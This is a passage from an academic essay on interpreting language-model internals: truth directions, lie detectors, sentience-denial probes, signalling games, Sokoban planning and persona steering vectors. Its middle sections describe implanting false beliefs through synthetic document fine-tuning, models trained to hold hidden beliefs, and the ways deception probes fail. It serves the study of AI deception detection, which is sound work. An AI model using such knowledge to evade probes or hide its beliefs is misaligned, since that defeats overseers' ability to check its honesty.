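A later step divides the whole activation vector by its length. The leftover terms make the vector longer after a false statement, so the division shrinks the model's prediction about the next subject. The model therefore makes confident predictions after true statements and less confident ones after false statements. The division also makes true and false statements linearly separable.

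In this model, the truth direction indicates whether a statement agrees with what the model has memorised. Ravfogel and colleagues define truth in their artificial data as the attribute that occurs most often with a subject, and say the direction can arise without any built-in semantics. If Rome had appeared as France's capital in most of the training data, "Rome" would have produced the cancellation.

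In their simplest version, true and false statements separated even when the model had trained only on true ones. A model that never met a falsehood in training can't owe its success to detecting them. So it would be hard for the exploitation view to give the separation the content *false*, however well a probe could read it. (In a version that could also learn where to direct its attention, training on true statements alone taught the model to ignore the earlier statement altogether.)

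Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text, since such clustering would make tracking truth worthwhile. In a set of news articles, annotators had marked 2.09% of event mentions as certainly false. If these were spread at random, two mentions from the same article would both be marked false 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If an article correctly reported that "the minister did not resign", the resignation would still be marked false.

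If a truth direction marks agreement with what a model has stored, the stored information is a better candidate for a belief than the direction is. Researchers can investigate that information by changing it. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they write many documents set in an imaginary world where some false claim is true, and train a model on them. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Slocum and colleagues found in "Believe It or Not" (2025) that this only sometimes implants a belief, and that it fails more often when the claim is implausible.

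Researchers can test whether a probe tracks the facts or the model's information by implanting a false claim in the model, so that the two differ. Suppose they train the model on documents in which Poland has moved its capital to Kraków. "The capital of Poland is Kraków" is still false, but it now agrees with what the model has learned. If a probe fitted before this training classifies the sentence as true afterwards, it is tracking the model's information rather than the facts, as a belief detector should.

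The reading alone wouldn't establish a belief, because the model might have learned only to accept one sentence. Researchers would also need to ask questions whose answers depend on the move without mentioning it, such as which city a new ambassador to Poland should look for a flat in. They could then argue with the model and see whether it gives up the claim more easily than it would a real fact. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* observes that anyone would use these methods to find out whether an ordinary model believed something. Implanting a claim lets researchers choose what to look for, but doesn't guarantee that the model believes it.

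### What a model believes in character

Lie detection makes the question of belief hard to avoid. Someone who says something false by mistake isn't lying, so to test a lie detector, researchers need examples of models saying what they believe to be false.

A common way to label these examples is to compare a model's answers in different contexts. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model, when instructed to deceive, gives a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. This assumes that the model's belief stays the same when the instruction changes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that this assumption can be wrong and gives examples from Google's Gemini models.

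In one example, the system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then said that it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect, so it wasn't just obeying an order to stay in character. The paper suggests that the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest mistake. The statement would be a lie by the usual rule, because Gemini gives a different name without the prompt.

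Another example comes from MASK, a widely used test of honesty. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. An actor who says false things on stage isn't lying. When the researchers told models in MASK scenarios to stop playing a role, the models almost always went back to being Gemini.

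In a third case, a user says that the right answer to a multiple-choice question will help him build a biological weapon, and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately to obstruct him. It may have been looking for a way to refuse within the required format, since a model trying to deceive him would be unlikely to add that explanation.

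Whether a reply is a lie depends on what the model believed when it gave the reply, which is what the detector is supposed to reveal. The choice of label can greatly change the detector's measured accuracy, even when the detector and the activations stay the same. Suppose a detector flags as lies 10 of 100 ordinary honest replies and 20 of 100 false replies that a model gave in character. If the in-character replies are lies, the detector classifies 90 + 20 of the 200 replies correctly, or 55%. If they are sincere, it classifies 90 + 80 correctly, or 85%.

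Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models adopt personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and people reviewed the 8,916 responses. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when true and false answers came from the same persona. This counts against the probes if they are supposed to detect factual falsehood, but if the persona has beliefs of its own, a probe that tracked them might be working correctly. The probes might also be tracking some property that merely correlates with truth in their training data, and von Klinski and colleagues call for data that separates the two.

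Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to establish what models believed before testing lie detectors on them. He used 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning and on new tasks. He compared four detectors. Two used the model's activations, one used the probabilities of its words, and one used its written reasoning. When 31 models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, lied because a prompt gave them a motive, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 models with hidden beliefs, the three detectors that didn't use the written reasoning did much worse. The one that used it scored 0.82, where guessing would score 0.5.

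That last score is high partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in the written reasoning, which the detector reads. He concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe. The result is harder to explain away than the one with personas, because a probe that had found a general marker of belief should have worked on both sets of models.

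### Predicting behaviour from a single number

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives a pragmatic definition of belief, close to Dennett's. Under this definition, a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by modelling it as an agent with that belief. Beliefs, desires and actions are related, so knowing two of them helps to predict the third. For example, a dog that wants food and believes there is some on the table will probably jump up.

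Inferring beliefs from actions is harder with language models. People have a fair idea of what animals want, so an animal's actions reveal something about its beliefs, but it is unclear what a language model wants, if anything. Conversation also involves few actions apart from speech. If a man says his tank is empty but drives past a petrol station, his driving is evidence that he doesn't believe what he said. If a chatbot says one thing and later the opposite, it has only made two statements, and neither is better evidence of its real view. Models that use tools provide more evidence because they do more than make statements.

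Like Dennett's view, the pragmatic definition doesn't require a truth direction or any other particular inner state. An explicit representation might be sufficient, according to the paper, but the definition gives researchers a reason to check what the representation predicts before calling it a belief.

Smolin and Wilder did the behavioural half of such a check when they explained 16 outputs per case with a single number, z. One number could encode any behaviour if the link between them were flexible enough, much as a sufficiently complicated translation can match any algorithm to a network. To guard against this, they required a higher z always to favour the same answer, and tested the model on kinds of question it hadn't been fitted to.

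The test used three descriptions of what is, for someone who only cares about average results, the same decision. A model could receive a minimum probability for saying "yes", be told that missing a case costs r times as much as a false alarm, or consider a bet that wins r points or loses one. Each sets a threshold of

τ = 1/(r + 1).

When r is 4, the threshold is 20%, so a model that thinks there is a 30% chance of kidney disease should say "yes" under all three descriptions. When r is 2, the threshold is 33.3% and it should say "no" to all three. Smolin and Wilder fitted one formula to two of the descriptions,

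logit Pr(yes) = α + β(logit(z) − logit(τ)),

and used it to predict the answers to the third. They also fitted it in two subject areas and tested it in the remaining one. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked "yes" answers above "no" answers almost perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. Weaker models did much worse. Adding a second number or a more flexible curve to their main model brought no detectable improvement.

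This is better evidence of belief, in the pragmatic sense, than a truth direction. It connects one state to many decisions, whereas most tests of truth directions check only whether the direction separates true sentences from false ones. But the predictions would be just as good if the model had no lasting state for z and worked out its confidence again for each question.

For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. A probe therefore adds little when a model answers honestly. It would be most useful when the model might be lying, but the model's answers are then a poor source of labels.

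Smolin and Wilder suggest that researchers can use a model's behaviour to work out what to look for inside it. For example, researchers could train a probe to predict z and then examine patients whom the model wrongly considers ill. If the probe's reading followed z rather than the diagnosis, and changing the activation changed all the decisions together, there would be good reason to regard the state as the model's degree of belief. The state could also be wrong about a patient even if the input contained no sentence about that patient's illness.

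### Whether denials of sentience are sincere

Language models usually deny being conscious, and nobody can check whether they are right. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) used truth directions to investigate whether the models believe these denials or have merely learned to give them.

They wrote 51 general questions, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", with versions about humans and about language models in general, and negated versions of each. They trained probes on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. They repeated these questions with instructions to always answer "Yes" or always answer "No", but kept the correct labels, so that the probes wouldn't simply predict what a model was about to say. They also added questions about whether the model knew how to do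 dangerous things, such as make explosives, because models may have learned to deny such knowledge.

The table gives the average probability of "Yes" for the positive versions, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. The first number in each cell is the model's answer and the second is the reading of a probe fitted by logistic regression.

| Model | Humans | Language models | The model itself |
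|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.97, 0.98 | 0.08, 0.04 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.18, 0.16 | 0.22, 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78, 0.93 | 0.17, 0.08 | 0.23, 0.06 |

The probe's readings agree with the model's denials, so Kaiser and Enderby found no sign that the denials were insincere. The readings can also differ from the model's answers, so the probe isn't just repeating them. When they told Qwen3-32B to answer "Yes" to everything, it did, but the probe's average reading for claims that it was sentient stayed below 0.25. On new questions about fraud and hacking, the readings were close to 1 where the model denied knowing things it very likely knew.

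Giving a question the same label under all three instructions still assumes that "always answer Yes" changes what the model says but not what it believes. This is more plausible here than for the prompt about Qwen, because the instruction contains no information about the subject. The test with fraud and hacking is less convincing. The correct answer to the positive version was always "Yes", both in the training questions about dangerous knowledge and in the test, so a probe could have learned that questions of this type have that answer. Adding questions about crimes that nobody has instructions for, such as making a fictional drug, would show whether it had.

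Kaiser and Enderby also tried two other truth probes, including the difference of averages that Marks and Tegmark recommended. Under the instruction to answer "Yes", the difference-of-averages probe's average reading for claims that Qwen3-32B was sentient rose from about 0.15 to 0.79. Both of the other probes were less accurate on held-out questions, so it was reasonable to rely on logistic regression. But readings along three directions in the same activations, each a candidate for the truth direction, supported different conclusions about what the model believed.

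Even a perfect probe of this kind would be evidence of sincerity only in a limited sense. If the direction marks agreement with what a model has learned, and the model has learned from many texts that language models aren't conscious, the probe will classify its denials of consciousness as true whether or not they are. Kaiser and Enderby accept that a model can be truthful and still lack accurate knowledge of itself, as people often do.

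The strangest results came from questions about particular senses, such as "Is it true that you can imagine sounds?" On questions about senses other than sight, GPT-OSS-20B gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.56 when asked about itself, but only 0.04 when asked about language models in general. The probe's reading for the questions about itself was 0.63. This may be because the model often took "you" to mean the person asking, as its written reasoning shows. If so, the probe may have correctly detected that the model accepted the sentence, but anyone who read the result as a belief about the model itself would have misidentified the proposition it accepted.

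## Whether guiding features describe or direct

Researchers find features in a model that they can use to control it, for example to make it ruder or change its route through a puzzle. A truth direction concerns statements, but it isn't obvious that these other features describe anything. They might be closer to instructions, in which case it would be a mistake to ask whether they are true, as it would be for "Close the door".

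### States that do both jobs

When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks come running. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) argues that the call has two contents. Its job is to bring the chicks to the food, so it has the directive content *come here and eat*. Coming helps the chicks only if there is food, so the call also has the descriptive content *there is food here*.

Millikan considers pushmi-pullyu states more primitive than pure descriptions and pure instructions, and doesn't think they are just a description joined to an instruction. She thinks the pure kinds are useful only to animals capable of some practical reasoning. A person who learns that there is food in the kitchen can't use the information without also having a desire to eat and some way of combining the two. The chick needs neither, because the hen's call makes it run straight away, and the hen's location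 determines where it goes.

Millikan suspects that human intentions also both describe and direct. Someone who intends to be in Leeds on Friday will buy a ticket, and will also treat being in Leeds as settled when a friend invites them to dinner that evening. Unlike the hen's call, which describes one thing and directs another, the intention describes and directs the same thing. She thinks it would have been wasteful for evolution to give the brain a second representation of the same future.

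Shea's conditions make the distinction more exact. Suppose a state R helps a system to perform its task.

- R has the directive content *produce C* if R's bringing about C is part of what explains the system's success.
- R has the descriptive content *C holds* if C's holding when R occurs is part of what explains the success, in a way that doesn't depend on R's bringing C about.

Without the last clause, every instruction that worked would also count as a description of its own result. Some states still meet both conditions, such as the brain's command to raise the right arm. When the brain sends this command, muscles in the legs and pelvis tense to keep the body balanced before any feedback arrives. The tensing helps because the arm is about to go up, and it would help just as much if something else were about to lift the arm and the brain state had only detected that. So the command means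 both *raise the arm* and *the arm will be up*.

Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that theories deriving content from biological functions, such as Millikan's, threaten to make every representation both descriptive and directive. On these theories, even a description has to prompt some range of behaviour, however wide, so it also seems to have the directive content *do one of these things*. Shea replies that such a vague instruction wouldn't explain why a system succeeds. This reply matters for neural networks because almost any activation can affect the output somehow. If such an effect were enough for directive content, nearly every feature would be partly an instruction.

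Ward (2026) sets a higher standard for directive states. They count as representations only if they help explain how a system achieves an outcome under varying conditions, so they can't be tied to one particular behaviour. The corridor robot's 3.2 produces one movement of the wheels, so it would fail this test. A state that got the robot to door D by whatever route was open might pass.

### A signal with nothing to break the tie

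The philosopher David Lewis devised a game in 1969 that shows how hard it can be to tell a description from an instruction. A sender sees which of two equally likely states holds and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Both players score a point if act 1 follows state 1 or act 2 follows state 2. Suppose they have settled on a perfect convention, with signal 1 for state 1 and act 1, and signal 2 for the others. Then

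The signal reduces uncertainty about the state from 1 bit to 0, so it carries 1 bit of information about the state, I(state; signal) = H(state) − H(state | signal) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. It also carries 1 bit of information about the act, I(act; signal) = H(act) − H(act | signal) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Signal 1 could mean *state 1 holds* or *do act 1*, and the numbers fit both readings equally well. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, concludes that such simple games don't have enough structure to separate the two, and that each signal refers to a state paired with an act. The corridor robot has the same problem, because its hidden value carries as much information about the letter someone typed as about the journey that follows.

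Huttegger develops Lewis's suggestion that the difference between a statement and an order depends on who has to deliberate. When vervet monkeys hear the alarm call for a snake, they stand on their hind legs and look around, and must then decide what to do. When they hear the call for a leopard, they usually run up a tree at once. So the snake call looks more like a statement and the leopard call more like an order. California ground squirrels usually give one alarm call for hawks and another for ground predators, but they sometimes use the hawk call for a ground predator that is close and the other call for a hawk that is far away. Huttegger suggests that the hawk call is an order for emergencies and the other call is a report for when there is time to think.

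Huttegger uses "deliberation" to mean any processing of information that eventually leads to an output, so the idea could apply to networks. A feature would look more descriptive if a lot of computation came between it and the output. However, *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) recounts Kevin Zollman's objection that the signals in Huttegger's own model still carry perfect information about both the state and the act. Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, prefers the criteria linguists use to classify types of clause. Those criteria are reasonable for languages but help little with activations, which have no grammar.

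Zollman's solution was to add a second receiver. In state 1 the first receiver should do act 1 and the second act 2, and in state 2 they should do the reverse. The sender can send both receivers the same signal, which they respond to differently, or send them different signals, which they respond to using the same rule. Averaged over the two receivers, a signal carries the following information.

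| Convention | About the state | About the act |
|---|---|---|
| Same signal to both receivers | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Different signals to the two receivers | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The first convention looks like reporting and the second like giving orders. But for either receiver alone, every signal still carries one bit about the state of the world and one bit about the receiver's act, so the signal describes as much as it directs. The two conventions differ in this respect only because the signal has more than one receiver.

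In Chen's game, a sender sees two facts, A and B, and sends a two-part message to a single receiver. The receiver also sees a third fact, C, which the sender doesn't see. The best act depends only on B if A has its first value, and on both B and C if A has its second. In the convention that interests Chen, one part of the message tracks A and the other tracks B.

| Value of A | What the second part carries about B | About the best act, without C | About the best act, once C is known |
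|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Second | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Chen treats the part that tracks A as a marker of whether the rest of the message is an order or a report. In simulations, players who learned by trial and error reached this convention in about a third of the cases where they ended up coordinating perfectly. Chen accepts that someone could still call the whole message a report, with the first part reporting A.

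The second row still contains a useful idea. If the receiver must combine a signal with other information before acting, the signal alone can't be an order to do any particular thing. The second corridor robot can start from any door, and its stored value of 3.2 leads to a different journey from each one, so that value is better understood as a position. The difference the robot computes, such as 2.1 for the trip from B to D, goes straight to the wheels and is at least an instruction.

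A state with several uses can also be an instruction, as the command to raise an arm shows. For Shea, the number of uses is therefore only a clue, and whether a state describes or directs depends on how the system's success is explained.

### Changing the goal while the world stays the same

These proposals suggest a test for networks. Moving door D, as in the earlier example, changes the world while the network stays the same. Researchers could instead keep the world fixed and change what the network is trying to do. Let f(w, g) be the value of a feature when the world is w and the goal is g. If the feature describes the world, then

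f(w, g) = f(w, g′)

for any two goals that both require the fact in question. If it directs behaviour, its value should change whenever the new goal calls for a different act. Changing the world and keeping the goal is less informative, because a closed road alters both a good map and a good set of directions.

Changing the letter typed into the original corridor robot doesn't settle whether its hidden value is a description or an instruction. Typing C instead of B raises the value from 1.1 to 1.9 while the corridor stays the same, which would make sense if the value were an instruction. But the letter also determines which door the value concerns, and a description of door C ought to differ from a description of door B. A fair test has to change what the robot should do about a door without changing the door. Suppose engineers train a new robot that receives a letter and one of three tasks.

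| Task, with the letter D | Hidden value if it gives the door's position | Hidden value if it gives the distance to drive |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the door | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Stop one metre before the door | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Stay still and flash a light if the door is over 2.5 metres away | 3.2 | 0 |

The original robot can perform only the task in the top row, where the two columns match. Its value has just one use, so it is probably best to treat it as a pushmi-pullyu state that means both *door D is 3.2 metres along* and *drive 3.2 metres*.

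The test can mislead in several ways. A network may not compute facts that its current goal doesn't require, so a feature that disappears under a new goal could still have been a description. A standing instruction, such as to brake for obstacles, might persist through every change of goal and so look like a description. A third problem, which is serious for research on planning, is that a network's prediction of its own behaviour should change with the goal even though it is a description, because the behaviour will change.

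### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid with walls. Some pushes can't be undone and make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. Its training was *model-free*, meaning that it learned from rewards without a built-in model of how moves change the board. They investigated whether it had learned to plan anyway.

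For each square, they tried to decode whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction. They also tried to decode whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. Each question had five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depended on what the agent went on to do, so they could change after every move.

The simplest probes received only the 32 activations that one layer of the network held at the position matching the square. They had 160 parameters, too few to learn much of the game themselves, but they did far better than probes that received the board instead. Adding the eight neighbouring positions barely improved their scores, although it helped the probes on the board considerably. This suggests that the network stores the information about each square at the matching position.

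When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In one example, the network started on an attractive route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target a box was heading for. It extended some paths forwards from boxes and others backwards from targets, often several at once. The researchers also changed the activations that encoded the plan, which let them steer the agent into forming and carrying out plans they had chosen.

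In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had found a similar plan representation, which affects the network's behaviour and predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead. The plan became longer and better over the first few steps of a level. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start, which gave it more time to compute, and the researchers showed that training rewards this.

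Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found sets of activations, which they call path channels, that each have one value per square. Each channel has a direction, and a high value on a square means that if a box is there, the network will push it that way. The connections between path channels encode how each move changes a position, and they extend the paths square by square. Negative values mark obstacles.

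Suppose a probe decodes "left" on some square. The decoded feature could encode a fact about the puzzle (*a push to the left here is part of a solution*), a prediction (*a box will go left from here*) or an intention (*push the box left*). The first reading is the easiest to test. If a level has two equally good solutions and the network marks only the one it will follow, the feature must encode more than a fact about the puzzle. But the probe's labels can't separate predictions from intentions, because they come from what the agent does, and when the agent carries out an intention, the matching prediction also comes true.

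In the steering experiments, altering the arrows changed what the agent did, so these plans don't merely predict its behaviour in the way a forecast predicts the weather. They could still be predictions, though, because a prediction can help to cause what it predicts. In Bovet's light-seeking robot, for example, the motor part's prediction controlled the wheels.

Shea's conditions give a good case for directive content, since the network apparently solves levels because the path activations bring about the right pushes. The same activations may also be descriptive. If the route for one box works only because another box will have moved out of the way, the network has to treat the other box's path as settled, just as the traveller treats being in Leeds as settled. The connections do something similar on a small scale, because a push to the right from one square continues the path on the next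 square, where the box will be. A settled path therefore seems best described as an "intention" in Millikan's sense, which both describes and directs. While the network is still trying out routes, an arrow is more like a supposition. Shea considers a similar reading of the rat's place cells, which during planning may stand for where the rat could be rather than where it is.

The connections between the channels are a better candidate for pure description, since pushing a box to the right moves it one square to the right wherever the targets are. (They would pass the goal-change test trivially, though, because weights stay fixed after training.)

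Running that test on the paths would require a different network, because moving a target in Sokoban changes both the board and the goal. Researchers could train one with an extra input that specifies which box belongs on which target. If they then changed only this input, the paths should change but the codes for walls and boxes shouldn't. Distinguishing predictions from intentions would require something other than the agent to move the boxes. For example, a program could sometimes take over for ten moves during training, after a warning, and always push the nearest box upwards. After the warning, a prediction should match the program's upcoming moves, while an intention should be dropped or put on hold until the agent regains control.

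### Steering a model's character

Features for character traits in language models raise the same question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes *persona vectors*, which researchers can extract automatically from a plain-language description of a trait. They collect activations from replies that show the trait and replies that don't, and subtract one average from the other, as Marks and Tegmark did for truth. To monitor the trait, researchers measure how far the model's activations lie along the resulting vector. To steer the model, they add a multiple of the vector to its activations, much as Nanda and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's board. A positive multiple strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Steering could reverse an unwanted change of character after further training, without retraining the model. The textbook also covers later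 work based on the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions. In that work, researchers extracted ten vectors, one for each end of each dimension, and showed that combining them could control several traits at once.

Suppose that adding a vector for rudeness makes a model rude. The vector might mean *be rude*, or it might mean *the person writing this is rude*. A model trained to continue text will continue a rude person's text rudely, so adding more of the vector should produce ruder replies on either reading.

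The way researchers make the vector builds in this ambiguity. In the replies they collect, rude words tend to follow rude words, so what the model has read is correlated with what it is about to do, like the state and the act in Lewis's game. The average could even mix two separate features, one for what the model has read and one for what it is about to do. Monitoring the vector doesn't resolve the ambiguity, since a high reading just before a rude reply fits both meanings.

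Researchers could test whether a rudeness vector describes text or directs behaviour by using tasks in which rude text calls for a polite response. In a hypothetical experiment, a model reads a company's reply to a customer while researchers add the rudeness vector to the model's activations for that reply.

| Task | If the vector means *this text is rude* | If the vector means *be rude* |
|---|---|---|
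| Continue the reply | Ruder text | Ruder text |
| Rate how rude the reply is | A higher rating | The same rating, perhaps rudely worded |
| Write an apology to suit the rudeness of the reply | A warmer apology | A ruder apology |

Experiments that only measure how rude the model's own writing becomes are confined to the top row, where the predictions agree.

Features for emotions should be analysed the same way. If a user writes that smoke is coming under the door, a feature for fear might represent the user's fear, the danger, or the tone the model is about to adopt. It would be hard to interpret the feature as an instruction to sound afraid if it stayed active while the model gave calm, practical advice. If adding the feature to an ordinary conversation made the model sound afraid, that wouldn't show whether the feature describes or directs, because a description of a frightened speaker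 could have the same effect.

### Instructions that are carried out but don't work

If a feature turns out to be purely directive, it has content but no truth value. An instruction to push a box left is satisfied if the box goes left and unsatisfied if it doesn't, but it is neither true nor false. The claim that the instruction was satisfied is true or false, but that claim is not the instruction's content. Treating the feature as directive also doesn't avoid Cummins's worry about degrees, because someone still has to decide whether a robot that drives 3.19 metres has carried out an instruction to drive 3.2.

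Reading a feature as a directive also changes how we explain errors. If the corridor robot's 3.2 is only an instruction to the wheels, then nothing is false or unsatisfied when the robot misses door D, and the instruction was just bad for the task. If 3.2 is a pushmi-pullyu state, it is false as a description but satisfied as an instruction.

Millikan gives a similar example from language, in which one sentence has more than one content. The chair of a meeting says, "The meeting is adjourned", but nobody pays attention and the members debate three more motions. The sentence is true in one respect, because the chair has the power to end the meeting by saying so. It is false as a prediction that the proceedings will stop, and unsatisfied as a direction to stop them.

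The Sokoban network's mistakes can be just as ambiguous. Bush and colleagues found that its plans were often flawed, and in one example a necessary arrow was missing from a square because the probe's output there was "never". If the agent later pushes a box off that square, "never" was false as a prediction. But if the arrows are intentions, the plan was only incomplete. The probe's score counts the square as an error either way.
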